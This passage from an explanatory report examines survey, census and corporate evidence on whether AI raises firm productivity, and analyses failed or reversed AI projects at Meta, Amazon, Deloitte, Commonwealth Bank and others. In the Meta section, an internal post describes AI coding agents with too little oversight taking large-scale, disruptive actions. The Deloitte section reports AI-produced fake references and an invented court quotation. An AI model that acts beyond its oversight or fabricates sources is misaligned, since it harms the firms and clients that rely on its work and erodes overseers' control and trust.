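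Even a real productivity gain among firms that use AI would be hard to see in national figures. If firms producing a fifth of the country's output raised their labour productivity by 4 percent over two years, the gain Aldasoro and colleagues found in Europe, they would add 0.4 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. The December revision alone changed the latest annual figure by 0.3 points.

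## What executives and employees report

A gain too small to detect in national statistics may still be obvious to the people who run a firm. In several surveys conducted in late 2025 and 2026, most executives reported no gain so far but expected one soon.

### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of the respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers. The researchers worked with central banks to get a broad sample, so their survey is better evidence than one by a company that sells AI services.

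About 69 percent of the firms used AI, most often to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours. Asked about the previous three years, 89 percent said AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee, and more than 90 percent said it had not changed employment. In a much larger US Census Bureau survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms reported no effect on employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

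The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year. They expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, so nearly half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25 percent. American employees, who answered the same questions, thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

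### Why American finance executives report a gain

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 748 American finance executives during the same winter for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, and the results were more positive. The executives reported that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025, and they expected a gain of 3 percent in 2026.

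As in the startup experiment, a few firms could account for much of the average. If 89 firms in 100 report no change and the other 11 gain 5 percent each, the average is 0.55 percent. But for the average to reach 1.8 percent, those 11 would need to gain about 16 percent each, which is hard to believe after so little use.

The wording of the questions probably explains more. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, while Baslandze and colleagues asked separately how much AI had changed labour productivity, revenue and employment. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity from the revenue and employment answers, the gain for 2025 was only about 0.8 percent in high-skill services, such as finance, and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Averages that small are fairly consistent with nine in ten firms seeing no effect.

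Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue is probably delayed, and that some improvements in quality don't yet show up in sales. They may be right, but a firm like the imaginary insurer, where faster drafting brings in no extra business, would never see the extra revenue. If they are right, revenue per employee should catch up over the next few years at the firms that reported the largest gains.

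The samples differ too. The American survey drew on an established panel of finance executives, plus members of business associations and Duke University alumni. Its main results give each firm equal weight, and half of the firms had 118 employees or fewer. The two studies share a researcher and a partner, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, so they are not fully independent. Baslandze and colleagues say the answers broadly agree where the questions overlap.

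Little of the American gain came from extra capital per worker, partly because many firms pay for AI through subscriptions, which don't count as capital. Firms that bought AI to develop products or better serve customers gained more than firms that mainly wanted to cut costs. That fits the online retailer's experience, where the chatbot's benefit came from answering questions that nobody had been answering.

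### How many firms use AI, by size

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It asks whether the business used AI in any function in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the results of six successive surveys, the last covering the period to October 4, 2026:

| Employees | Share of American businesses using AI |
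|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use varies little with size among businesses with fewer than 50 employees, but it varies a lot among larger ones. It also varies by industry: in early May, 33.9 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 19.8 percent of all businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

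Trends in these figures need careful reading because the question has changed twice. Until November 2025, it covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent of firms said yes. A broader wording then immediately raised the figure to about 18 percent. Since October 19, 2026, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, and Willison wonders whether this will affect the answers.

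In the European Union, 20 percent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU statistics agency, in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. Large firms were about three times as likely as small ones to use AI, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*.

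These rates are far below the 69 percent that Yotzov and colleagues found. The American surveys differ from one another just as widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of them. At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of firms used AI, and a survey of workers found that about 41 percent used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives put adoption at about 78 percent.

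*Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) attributes the gap to how each survey counts firms. The Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaper and a bank with 40,000 staff as one firm each, while the Atlanta Fed weights firms by their number of employees. If nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth has 910, and only the tenth uses AI, the adoption rate is 10 percent when each firm counts equally and 91 percent when firms are weighted by employees.

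Weighting can't explain the whole gap, though. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted its own firms by employment, the rate rose only from 18 to 32 percent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who answers, who agrees to take part and what they count as using AI.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. More than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate card company, paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than most firms are, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product.

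Use within firms is also limited. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers. They found that people used generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers used it.

### Large companies and AI agents

The consulting firm McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when executives believe that AI pays off and that firms must reorganise to benefit from it. Its annual survey is still useful because it asks about AI agents, which the official surveys barely cover. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, collected online in May and June 2026.

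Forty percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. "Scaling" means going beyond experiments and pilots in at least one business function, so a company that had done so only in its IT department would count.

Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but 37 percent credited it with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. The 37 percent is a loose measure, since any positive contribution counts and the respondents included middle managers and junior staff who may not know what drives the company's profit.

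McKinsey's main argument for redesign comes from its "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and call its value significant. Nearly three quarters of them said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This is weaker support for the theory of complementary investment than it sounds, because there were only 92 high performers and the same person reported both the redesign and the profit. Somebody enthusiastic about AI is likely to overstate both.

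The group sizes also weaken the argument. Three quarters of the 92 high performers is about 69 people, and a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents is about 357. So roughly five in six of the respondents who reported a fundamental redesign were not high performers. Either redesign often fails to improve results, or it takes longer than these firms have had, or respondents call fairly ordinary changes fundamental.

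The survey also provides a rare check on executives' forecasts. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years, so the gap isn't due to a change in who responded. Baslandze and colleagues found that finance executives predict their own firms' sales, prices and wages quite accurately a year ahead. Predicting the effects of AI seems to be harder, which is a reason to treat the expected 1.4 percent productivity gain with caution.

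### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

The most quoted figure on corporate AI is much weaker than any of these. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They work with NANDA, a project from MIT that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5 percent of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth. Three days later, another Fortune article (2025) said investors had treated the research as an indictment of AI as a whole, which wasn't quite what it found.

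The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed over 300 public AI projects between January and June 2025. The 95 percent comes from this comparison of two kinds of tool:

| Share of organisations that | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
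| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 5 percent success figure applies only to task-specific tools, and it counts the 80 percent of organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. Among those that did run one, 5 in 20 succeeded, compared with 40 in 50 for chatbots. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, 5 percent is two or three organisations.

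The definition of success also changes. Beside the table, it means that users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and the researchers looked for financial returns six months after the pilot. They acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems. A firm that never measured its returns could easily be counted among those with "zero return".

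Elsewhere, the same report gives deployment rates of about 67 percent for tools developed with outside partners and about 33 percent for tools built in-house. Those rates are inconsistent with 95 percent of pilots failing. The report also recommends AI agents that learn from feedback, and lists NANDA's own framework among the technologies that will determine which firms succeed.

The interviews are more useful than the headline. Large companies ran the most pilots but brought the fewest into full use. They took nine months or longer to do so, while the fastest mid-sized companies took about 90 days. Buyers wanted tools that fit their existing systems with little disruption, which is understandable but suggests that many were looking for a faster version of the old process.

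### Workslop

Another widely quoted survey looks at how one employee's use of AI can create work for others. Stanford researchers and BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, coined the term "workslop" for AI output that looks polished but leaves colleagues to do the real work, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025).

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. About 40 percent said they had received workslop in the previous month. Each incident took an average of two hours to resolve, and the report estimates the cost at $186 per employee per month and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. BetterUp sells coaching as a remedy.

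The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40 percent who received workslop: $186 × 12 months × 4,000 people is about $8.9 million. But a BetterUp researcher told AB magazine, a publication for accountants, that dealing with workslop took about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. That is a sixth of the two hours, so the extra cost would be about $1.5 million a year for the same company.

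Even that may not be a net loss, because the survey didn't count the sender's time. If a colleague saves 40 minutes by letting AI write a report and the reader loses 20, the company gains 20 minutes. Respondents also had to guess whether AI had produced a bad document, and people wrote bad documents before AI too. The survey is decent evidence that many workers feel AI has shifted work onto them, but poor evidence of how much this costs.

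### What executives say is holding them back

More than 40 percent of the firms in the American finance survey did not invest in AI in 2025. When explaining why, 42 percent of firms said the technology was too immature, and 36 percent said their staff lacked the training to use it. Privacy concerns were also common.

Executives who have already bought AI tend to give different reasons. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports on a private dinner in autumn 2026 at which human resources executives discussed why individual gains weren't adding up to company-wide gains. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Others said entire workflows might need to be redesigned. Brian Elliott of Charter, the workplace consulting firm that hosted the dinner, said AI had made writing code faster but had not sped up decisions about what to do with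 the code.

Some firms are delaying their use of AI because they fear liability. Banks worry about hacking, or about having to pay when an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". Insurers face the unsettled question of who is liable for a wrong payment, which a better AI model wouldn't resolve.

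The complaint about workflows fits the theory of bottlenecks, but several of the people making it sell help with redesign, and Hornby said his firm was getting a surge of business from such work. Anthropic, an AI developer, listed organisations' natural resistance to change as an obstacle to its growth when it filed to go public, but a vendor has an interest in blaming its customers' habits rather than its product. Cost is another obstacle, and about one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said that operating costs had limited their use of AI.

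### Why people can overstate or understate the effect

Executives have reasons to exaggerate AI's benefits. Those who approved the spending want to have been right, and those speaking to investors want to seem up to date. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on investor calls, although its effect isn't clear in aggregate data. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. Employees can overestimate the time AI saves without meaning to, because they notice the quick first draft and forget the corrections.

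Executives may also underestimate how much AI their staff use. Challapally and colleagues found that only 40 percent of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, while employees at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for work. Their sample is weak, but employees who expect extra work or job cuts have a reason not to report the time they save.

A small effect is also easy to miss. If a firm's sales per employee normally rise or fall by 5 percent a year, its finance chief is unlikely to notice a 1 percent gain from AI and would naturally report "no effect."

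Competition can hide even a large gain, as it may have at small factories that passed the savings from cheap electricity on to customers. If every insurer handled 10 percent more policies per employee and cut its premiums by about 9 percent, sales per employee would stay the same, and an executive could truthfully report no change.

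## AI projects that failed, and how to recognise failure

When an executive reports no gain from AI, the project may have failed or may not have produced its gains yet. Both kinds of project look the same during the initial dip of the J-curve, so defenders of a losing project can always say that the gains are coming. An outsider needs evidence other than the loss itself to judge that claim.

### Telling an early loss from a failure

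The insurer in the opening example spends $50,000 a week to settle 320 claims, or about $156 per claim. Suppose two such insurers each buy the $4,000-a-week AI system and keep all their staff, which raises the cost to about $169 per claim. One of them also starts rebuilding its claims process. The table gives invented results for both.

| | Before AI | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
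| **Rebuilds the process** | | | |
| Cost per settled claim | $156 | $169 | $140 |
| Days from report to payment | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Claims reopened because of errors | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| **Only buys the software** | | | |
| Cost per settled claim | $156 | $169 | $169 |
| Days from report to payment | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claims reopened because of errors | 5% | 6% | 6% |

After six months, an insurer that is rebuilding its work around AI looks slightly worse than one that has only bought licences. The only sign in the first insurer's favour is what it has changed. For example, it might no longer require a supervisor to sign small claims. Differences in cost, time and errors appear later.

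Change alone is weak evidence of progress, because a redesign that is going wrong also changes a lot. Most people who told McKinsey that their firms had fundamentally redesigned work did not report large profits from AI. A lack of change is stronger evidence of failure. A firm that has changed nothing after a year has made little of the hidden investment that causes the dip in the J-curve, so the J-curve can't explain its poor results.

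The firm also needs to set a deadline before it starts, or it can go on waiting for the promised gains indefinitely. American manufacturers recovered their early losses so slowly that a patient board could wait a very long time. Some effects on a single office process can be measured much sooner. An insurer that settles 320 claims a week has about 1,280 results a month, so if the share of reopened claims rose from 5 percent one month to 7 percent the next, the rise would be unlikely to be chance. Costs take longer to judge because the firm may be paying for the old and new systems at once. Once the new process is running, a few months seems a fair test for time and errors, and a year or two for costs.

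Firms can also choose a measure that makes a project look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 customers phone with a problem. Half the problems are easy and cost $2 each in staff time, and half are hard and cost $10 each, for a total of $6,000. The firm then installs a voice bot, software that talks to callers, at $1 per call. The bot solves the easy problems, and the other 500 customers have to call again to reach a person. The firm now spends $1,000 on the bot and $5,000 on staff, which is still $6,000. But it has handled 1,500 calls, so its cost per call has fallen from $6 to $4. Its cost per solved problem is still $6, and half the customers have had to call twice.

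Rework can also go unnoticed when it falls on another department's budget. The drafting tool in the opening example saves 15 minutes per claim. If five more claims in every 100 lead to complaints, and each complaint takes the complaints department five hours, the extra work also averages 15 minutes per claim, but the claims department would still report a saving.

Reversed job cuts are the easiest sign of failure to see from outside. They show that the firm misjudged how much work would remain, though the AI tool may work well. A firm that keeps its cuts hasn't necessarily succeeded, since its customers may be waiting longer.

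### A system that never reached patients

In October 2013, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and IBM announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, which used IBM's Watson software. It was supposed to analyse the medical records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients to help clinicians advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016. By then it had cost more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, and doctors were not using it to treat patients.

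The University of Texas System's audit of MD Anderson's Watson project doesn't show that Watson gave bad advice, though people often cite the project as proof that it did. The auditors examined how MD Anderson had managed and bought the system. They did not evaluate its scientific or functional abilities, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that they found the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules. An IBM spokesperson called the pilot a success that MD Anderson could probably have taken further.

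Even if IBM was right about the software, the project fails on cost per completed case, because after three years there were no completed cases. The J-curve doesn't excuse the failure either, because staff learn a new process by running it, and nobody was running this one. MD Anderson began looking for contractors to replace IBM, so it seems to have blamed the arrangement with IBM rather than the idea.

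### A report that nobody checked

Deloitte Australia's failure cost much less, and its cause is much clearer. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm 440,000 Australian dollars (about 290,000 US dollars) for a report, which the department published in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed false references in it and alerted the media (Fortune, 2025).

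Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a deputy secretary then called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the same day. The department also asked for a check of every reference and citation and a personal assurance that the final report would be correct.

Deloitte admitted using AI to produce a report for the government and agreed to a partial refund (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The errors included three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes.

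Checking the references would have been quick, but either nobody did it or somebody did it badly. If a report has 150 references and it takes five minutes to confirm that each one exists, checking them all takes 12 and a half hours, which is very little for a report at that price. In the model by Xu and colleagues, AI stops being worthwhile when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, which was not the case here. An academic who was not on the payroll, then the client's officials, and finally Deloitte had to do the rework.

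A firm can fix this sort of failure with little redesign by having one named person confirm every source before a report goes out. But unless the firm pays for that time, staff will skip the check again at the next tight deadline.

### Advice from an outdated page

Some AI systems give bad answers because the firm's own records are wrong. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. One was a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

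Amazon and the press disagree about AI's role in a run of incidents at the company. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had originally listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the real cause was that its systems had let one user's error spread further than it should have.

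Amazon's account of the number of incidents is probably more reliable than the Financial Times's, since the newspaper corrected some of its first claims. But Amazon's statement that the cause "was unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own description of what happened. The engineer made the error by following the AI tool's advice, and a weak safeguard then made the damage worse. A firm that fixed only one of these problems would still be at risk.

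Large old organisations have many outdated internal pages, and experienced employees often know which ones to ignore. An AI agent doesn't, so somebody has to correct or remove them. This is a switching barrier in the strict sense, because a new firm has no twenty-year-old wiki to clean up. It also fits Henderson and Clark's argument that much of what a firm knows is in its habits rather than its documents.

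Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site, according to documents that CNBC obtained. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Any checks it did add would use up some of the time that the tools had saved. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, which may have left too few people to catch errors, but none of this reporting establishes a link.

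### Job cuts before the work had gone

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a different mistake. It introduced a voice bot to take some customer service calls, and in July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 jobs. According to the union, the bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls.

Staff said the opposite. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and had told team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not disclose its call figures.

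The bank reversed the decision in August. It said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and let them keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or leave, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. Information Age reports that the union credited the reversal to weeks of pressure from workers.

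The bank's statement confirms that it misjudged the jobs, but not that the bot was faulty. According to Quartz (2026), the technology failed and caused a surge in calls. Calls can rise for other reasons, such as a new fee or a fault in the bank's app, and the union had an interest in presenting the most damaging version. Still, the bank backed down in about a month without publishing figures that supported its case, which makes the union's account fairly credible.

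The reversal also came too soon for the J-curve to apply, since the bank hadn't spent a year teaching people a new process. It had counted the saving before confirming that the work had gone. The overtime and the team leaders answering phones were the warning signs, and a manager who watched only the number of calls the bot answered could have missed both. If the bank had waited three months and then cut jobs through ordinary departures, the same mistake would have cost it very little. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, the union wanted the bank to train employees for new roles alongside AI. It did not oppose the technology itself.

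### Klarna and Verizon

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a useful contrast because it is much younger than most banks and has no branches or decades-old customer service departments. It automated customer support enthusiastically. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do every job that people do. Fortune (2025) reports that by May he was saying Klarna had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality, and would invest in human support.

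Many people took this as an admission that AI had failed, but Klarna kept using it. The company still didn't replace most employees who left, and its new customer service hires were freelancers. According to a news report on LexisNexis, Siemiatkowski later said the AI could do the work of about 850 agents and passed complicated problems to people quickly. Klarna was also developing a second version of its chatbot.

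Klarna set the wrong target. It measured cost and reduced it, but then found that customers disliked the result. The correction looks more like an early loss than a failure, since the company kept changing the process and kept the part that worked. But Klarna hasn't shown that its cost per solved problem fell, and the estimate of 850 agents' worth of work comes from its own chief executive.

According to the same report, Verizon, the American telecommunications company, also returned to human agents in 2026 after trying to hand calls to AI. Ivan Berg, who leads AI work in Verizon's service for business customers, said that about 40 percent of consumers want to talk to a person and are frustrated that they can't.

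Klarna and Verizon both moved towards using AI for simple questions and people for difficult ones. If old procedures were the main problem, Klarna should have done much better than Verizon. Two companies can't settle the matter, but they suggest that the difficulty was partly in the work itself and would have affected a new entrant too.

### Much more code, somewhat more output

The largest reversal of 2026 was at Meta. In January its finance chief, Susan Li, said that output per engineer had risen 30 percent since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI agents that write code, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Meta was also planning a reorganisation called Project OT (Organization Transformation). It considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent and giving much of the work to AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some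 teams by 60%*, which cites a Reuters investigation.

Meta scheduled the layoffs in two waves, for May and November. On May 19, hours before the first wave, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cancelled the second. The company laid off about 10 percent of its workforce the next day. According to Arise News, internal data reportedly showed that the agents were not producing the gains the plan required.

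TechSpot reports figures from the same investigation that compare Meta's results with those of a year earlier, and some of the signs can be applied to them. New or upgraded features rose 36 percent, and dividing each of the other figures by that growth gives a rough measure per completed piece of work.

| | Change from a year earlier | Change per feature shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal software | up 220% | up 135% |
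| Major technical and security incidents | up 40% | up 3% |
| Time employees spent on incidents | up 70% | up 25% |

Engineers and agents were making far more code changes, but each feature took more than twice as many of them. Anyone who counted code changes would have thought that productivity had tripled. (The comparison is loose, since many changes to internal software have nothing to do with a particular feature.)

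The rise in incidents alarmed Meta's staff. In April, one internal post said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". But incidents per feature hardly rose, and each incident took only about a fifth longer to deal with. If incidents had taken up 5 percent of engineers' time before, they would now take up 8.5 percent, which offsets only a small part of a 36 percent rise in features. This calculation leaves out the harm to users, and a single bad security breach could outweigh the benefit of a year of faster coding.

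On these numbers, the tools probably helped, but the staffing plan failed. If a team loses 60 percent of its people, each remaining person must produce two and a half times as much to keep output the same. Even if Meta's headcount had stayed the same while features rose, and AI had caused the whole rise, the company could have cut only about 26 percent of its staff without shipping fewer features than the year before.

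Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, restructure teams and move people into priority areas. It declined to comment on the incident figures. Reuters based its account on scores of internal documents and more than 20 interviews, which support the sequence of events well. But the percentages come from posts that Meta's employees wrote for other purposes, and outsiders cannot check how they counted a "feature" or an "incident".

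The reorganisation had problems that had little to do with software. One new AI engineering unit reportedly had up to 50 employees per manager. In June, Zuckerberg told staff that the company had made mistakes and would scale back managers' expanded responsibilities (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). Older American plants that used more AI similarly lost management routines, although Meta removed its managers on purpose. Meta has far more AI engineers than any insurer, yet it still overestimated what the agents could take over.

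### How the failures came to light

The public learned of each of these failures because someone outside management had a reason and a way to make it public. Commonwealth Bank staff had a union with access to a tribunal. An academic happened to check Deloitte's footnotes. Employees or others with access to internal documents gave them to reporters covering Amazon and Meta. MD Anderson belongs to a state university system, which has auditors. If a private insurer with no union had quietly cancelled a claims project, the public would probably not have learned of it in any of these ways.

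Reported cases cannot be used to estimate how often AI projects fail, because the share of failures that becomes public is unknown. Suppose 1,000 large firms each try to rebuild a process, and the press reports five failures. There might have been 100 failures or 700. If the press reports more failures in 2026 than in 2025, more projects may have failed, more firms may have tried, or editors may have become more interested. The cases can neither confirm nor refute the claim that 95 percent of pilots fail.

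Individual cases are much better evidence of how projects fail than of how often they fail. One well-documented case is enough to show that a large bank can cut jobs on a wrong forecast of its own call volumes, or that an AI tool can cause an outage by relying on an outdated page. A firm can check for those weaknesses without knowing how common they are. The explanations come from people who were defending themselves or attacking somebody else, so the details that both sides accept are usually the most reliable.

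The headlines also obscure what failed. Klarna, Amazon and Meta all kept using AI and corrected a target, a safeguard or a staffing plan. This makes "AI project failure" a poor category for counting, because a bank that reversed 45 job cuts and a hospital that spent $62.1 million on a system it didn't use would each count as one failure.

### Ford's return to experienced engineers

Reports of success have the opposite bias, because companies announce their successes. Among established firms that report a gain, Ford is the best documented, and it reported a failure first. Its managers had relied heavily on automated quality systems. Charles Poon, its vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly believed that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's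 *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

Over three years Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they reprogram the AI tools, train younger staff and run compulsory weekly reviews in which engineers look for weak points in a design before it reaches a factory. On the assembly line, a separate AI system uses smartphone cameras to inspect parts such as hose and electrical connections. It alerts the operator to any fault it detects, so that the operator can fix the part before it moves on. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants.

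This redesigns the process rather than just speeding up a step. Engineers now look for faults at the design stage, and operators correct faults at the station where they occur instead of leaving them for a dealer to repair.

The evidence on errors is favourable. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 initial quality survey, which is independent of Ford. But the ranking also depends on how other carmakers did, and it covers new cars, so it doesn't yet show how well they will last.

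The evidence on cost is less clear. Ford issued a record number of recalls in 2025 and still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026. Kumar Galhotra, its chief operating officer, called these costs a lagging measure, because recalls mostly concern cars designed earlier. That explanation is reasonable, but a manager would also give it if the project were failing. Galhotra declined to say when recalls would fall, so this part of the claim has no deadline. Rogelberg gives no figures for elapsed time or for the cost of designing a car.

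It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from AI. Ford added experienced people, cameras and weekly reviews over the same few years, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, gave most of the credit to hard work. If the three are complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, it makes no sense to divide the credit between them. The claim that AI caused Ford's recalls is no better supported. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the recalls to AI in its title, but the automated note explaining its classification does not indicate that the AI systems malfunctioned.

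### Thinner evidence from IBM and Lloyds

IBM gave an AI system much of the work of its human resources department. According to Quartz, the system handled about 94 percent of the requests it received and left the rest to people, including cases that called for ethical judgement. This changed who does the work, and a high completion rate is better evidence of productive use than the number of licences.

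The 94 percent may still overstate the saving. If a simple request took a person 5 minutes and a hard one took 90, then out of every 100 requests the 94 simple ones would have taken 470 minutes and the 6 hard ones 540, so over half the work would remain. IBM may have saved more or less than that, but we can't work out the actual saving from the completion rate alone, and Quartz gives no figures for cost, waiting time or mistakes.

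IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Quartz presents this as a sign of the limits of automation, but the plan covers every part of the company, so IBM could be hiring more salespeople and programmers even if its human resources system works perfectly.

IBM passes one test, but its results on the others are unknown. The online retailer's agent for contesting payment reversals at least has a more useful measure, the share of disputes won.

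The chief executive of Lloyds Banking Group in Britain said that AI had been worth £50 million in the past year and would bring more than £100 million in 2026, as the bank made more use of AI agents, according to City AM's *What happens now after Lloyds Bank’s tech disaster?*. The forecast is for a specific year, so Lloyds could fail to meet it. But the total isn't tied to any particular process, and an outsider can't tell whether it counts cash that the bank stopped spending or staff time that moved to other work.

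## Does the comparison with electricity hold for AI?

None of these companies has finished rebuilding a large process around AI, so their experience can't show how long a full rebuild takes. People who forecast the timing usually rely on the comparison with electricity, but they disagree about how far it applies.

In *Can AI make cutlery?*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of England, Bailey (2026) called AI the likely next general-purpose technology and warned that the gains might take time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. They reject the view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove every organisational and legal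 obstacle. They also reject the opposite view, that existing organisations and rules are fixed and technology must fit around them.

Andrew McAfee, who is connected with the AI advisory firm Workhelix, expects a faster payoff. His *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a colleague, Rock, who wrote 10,000 lines of usable code in a day. Lines of code are a poor measure of what a firm produces, as Meta found. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (March 2026) estimates that time saved could add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over a year, and calls even that almost certainly too generous. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, doubts that AI will match even the short computer boom around 2000, when American output per hour grew by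 about 3 percent a year.

### What a firm has to rebuild

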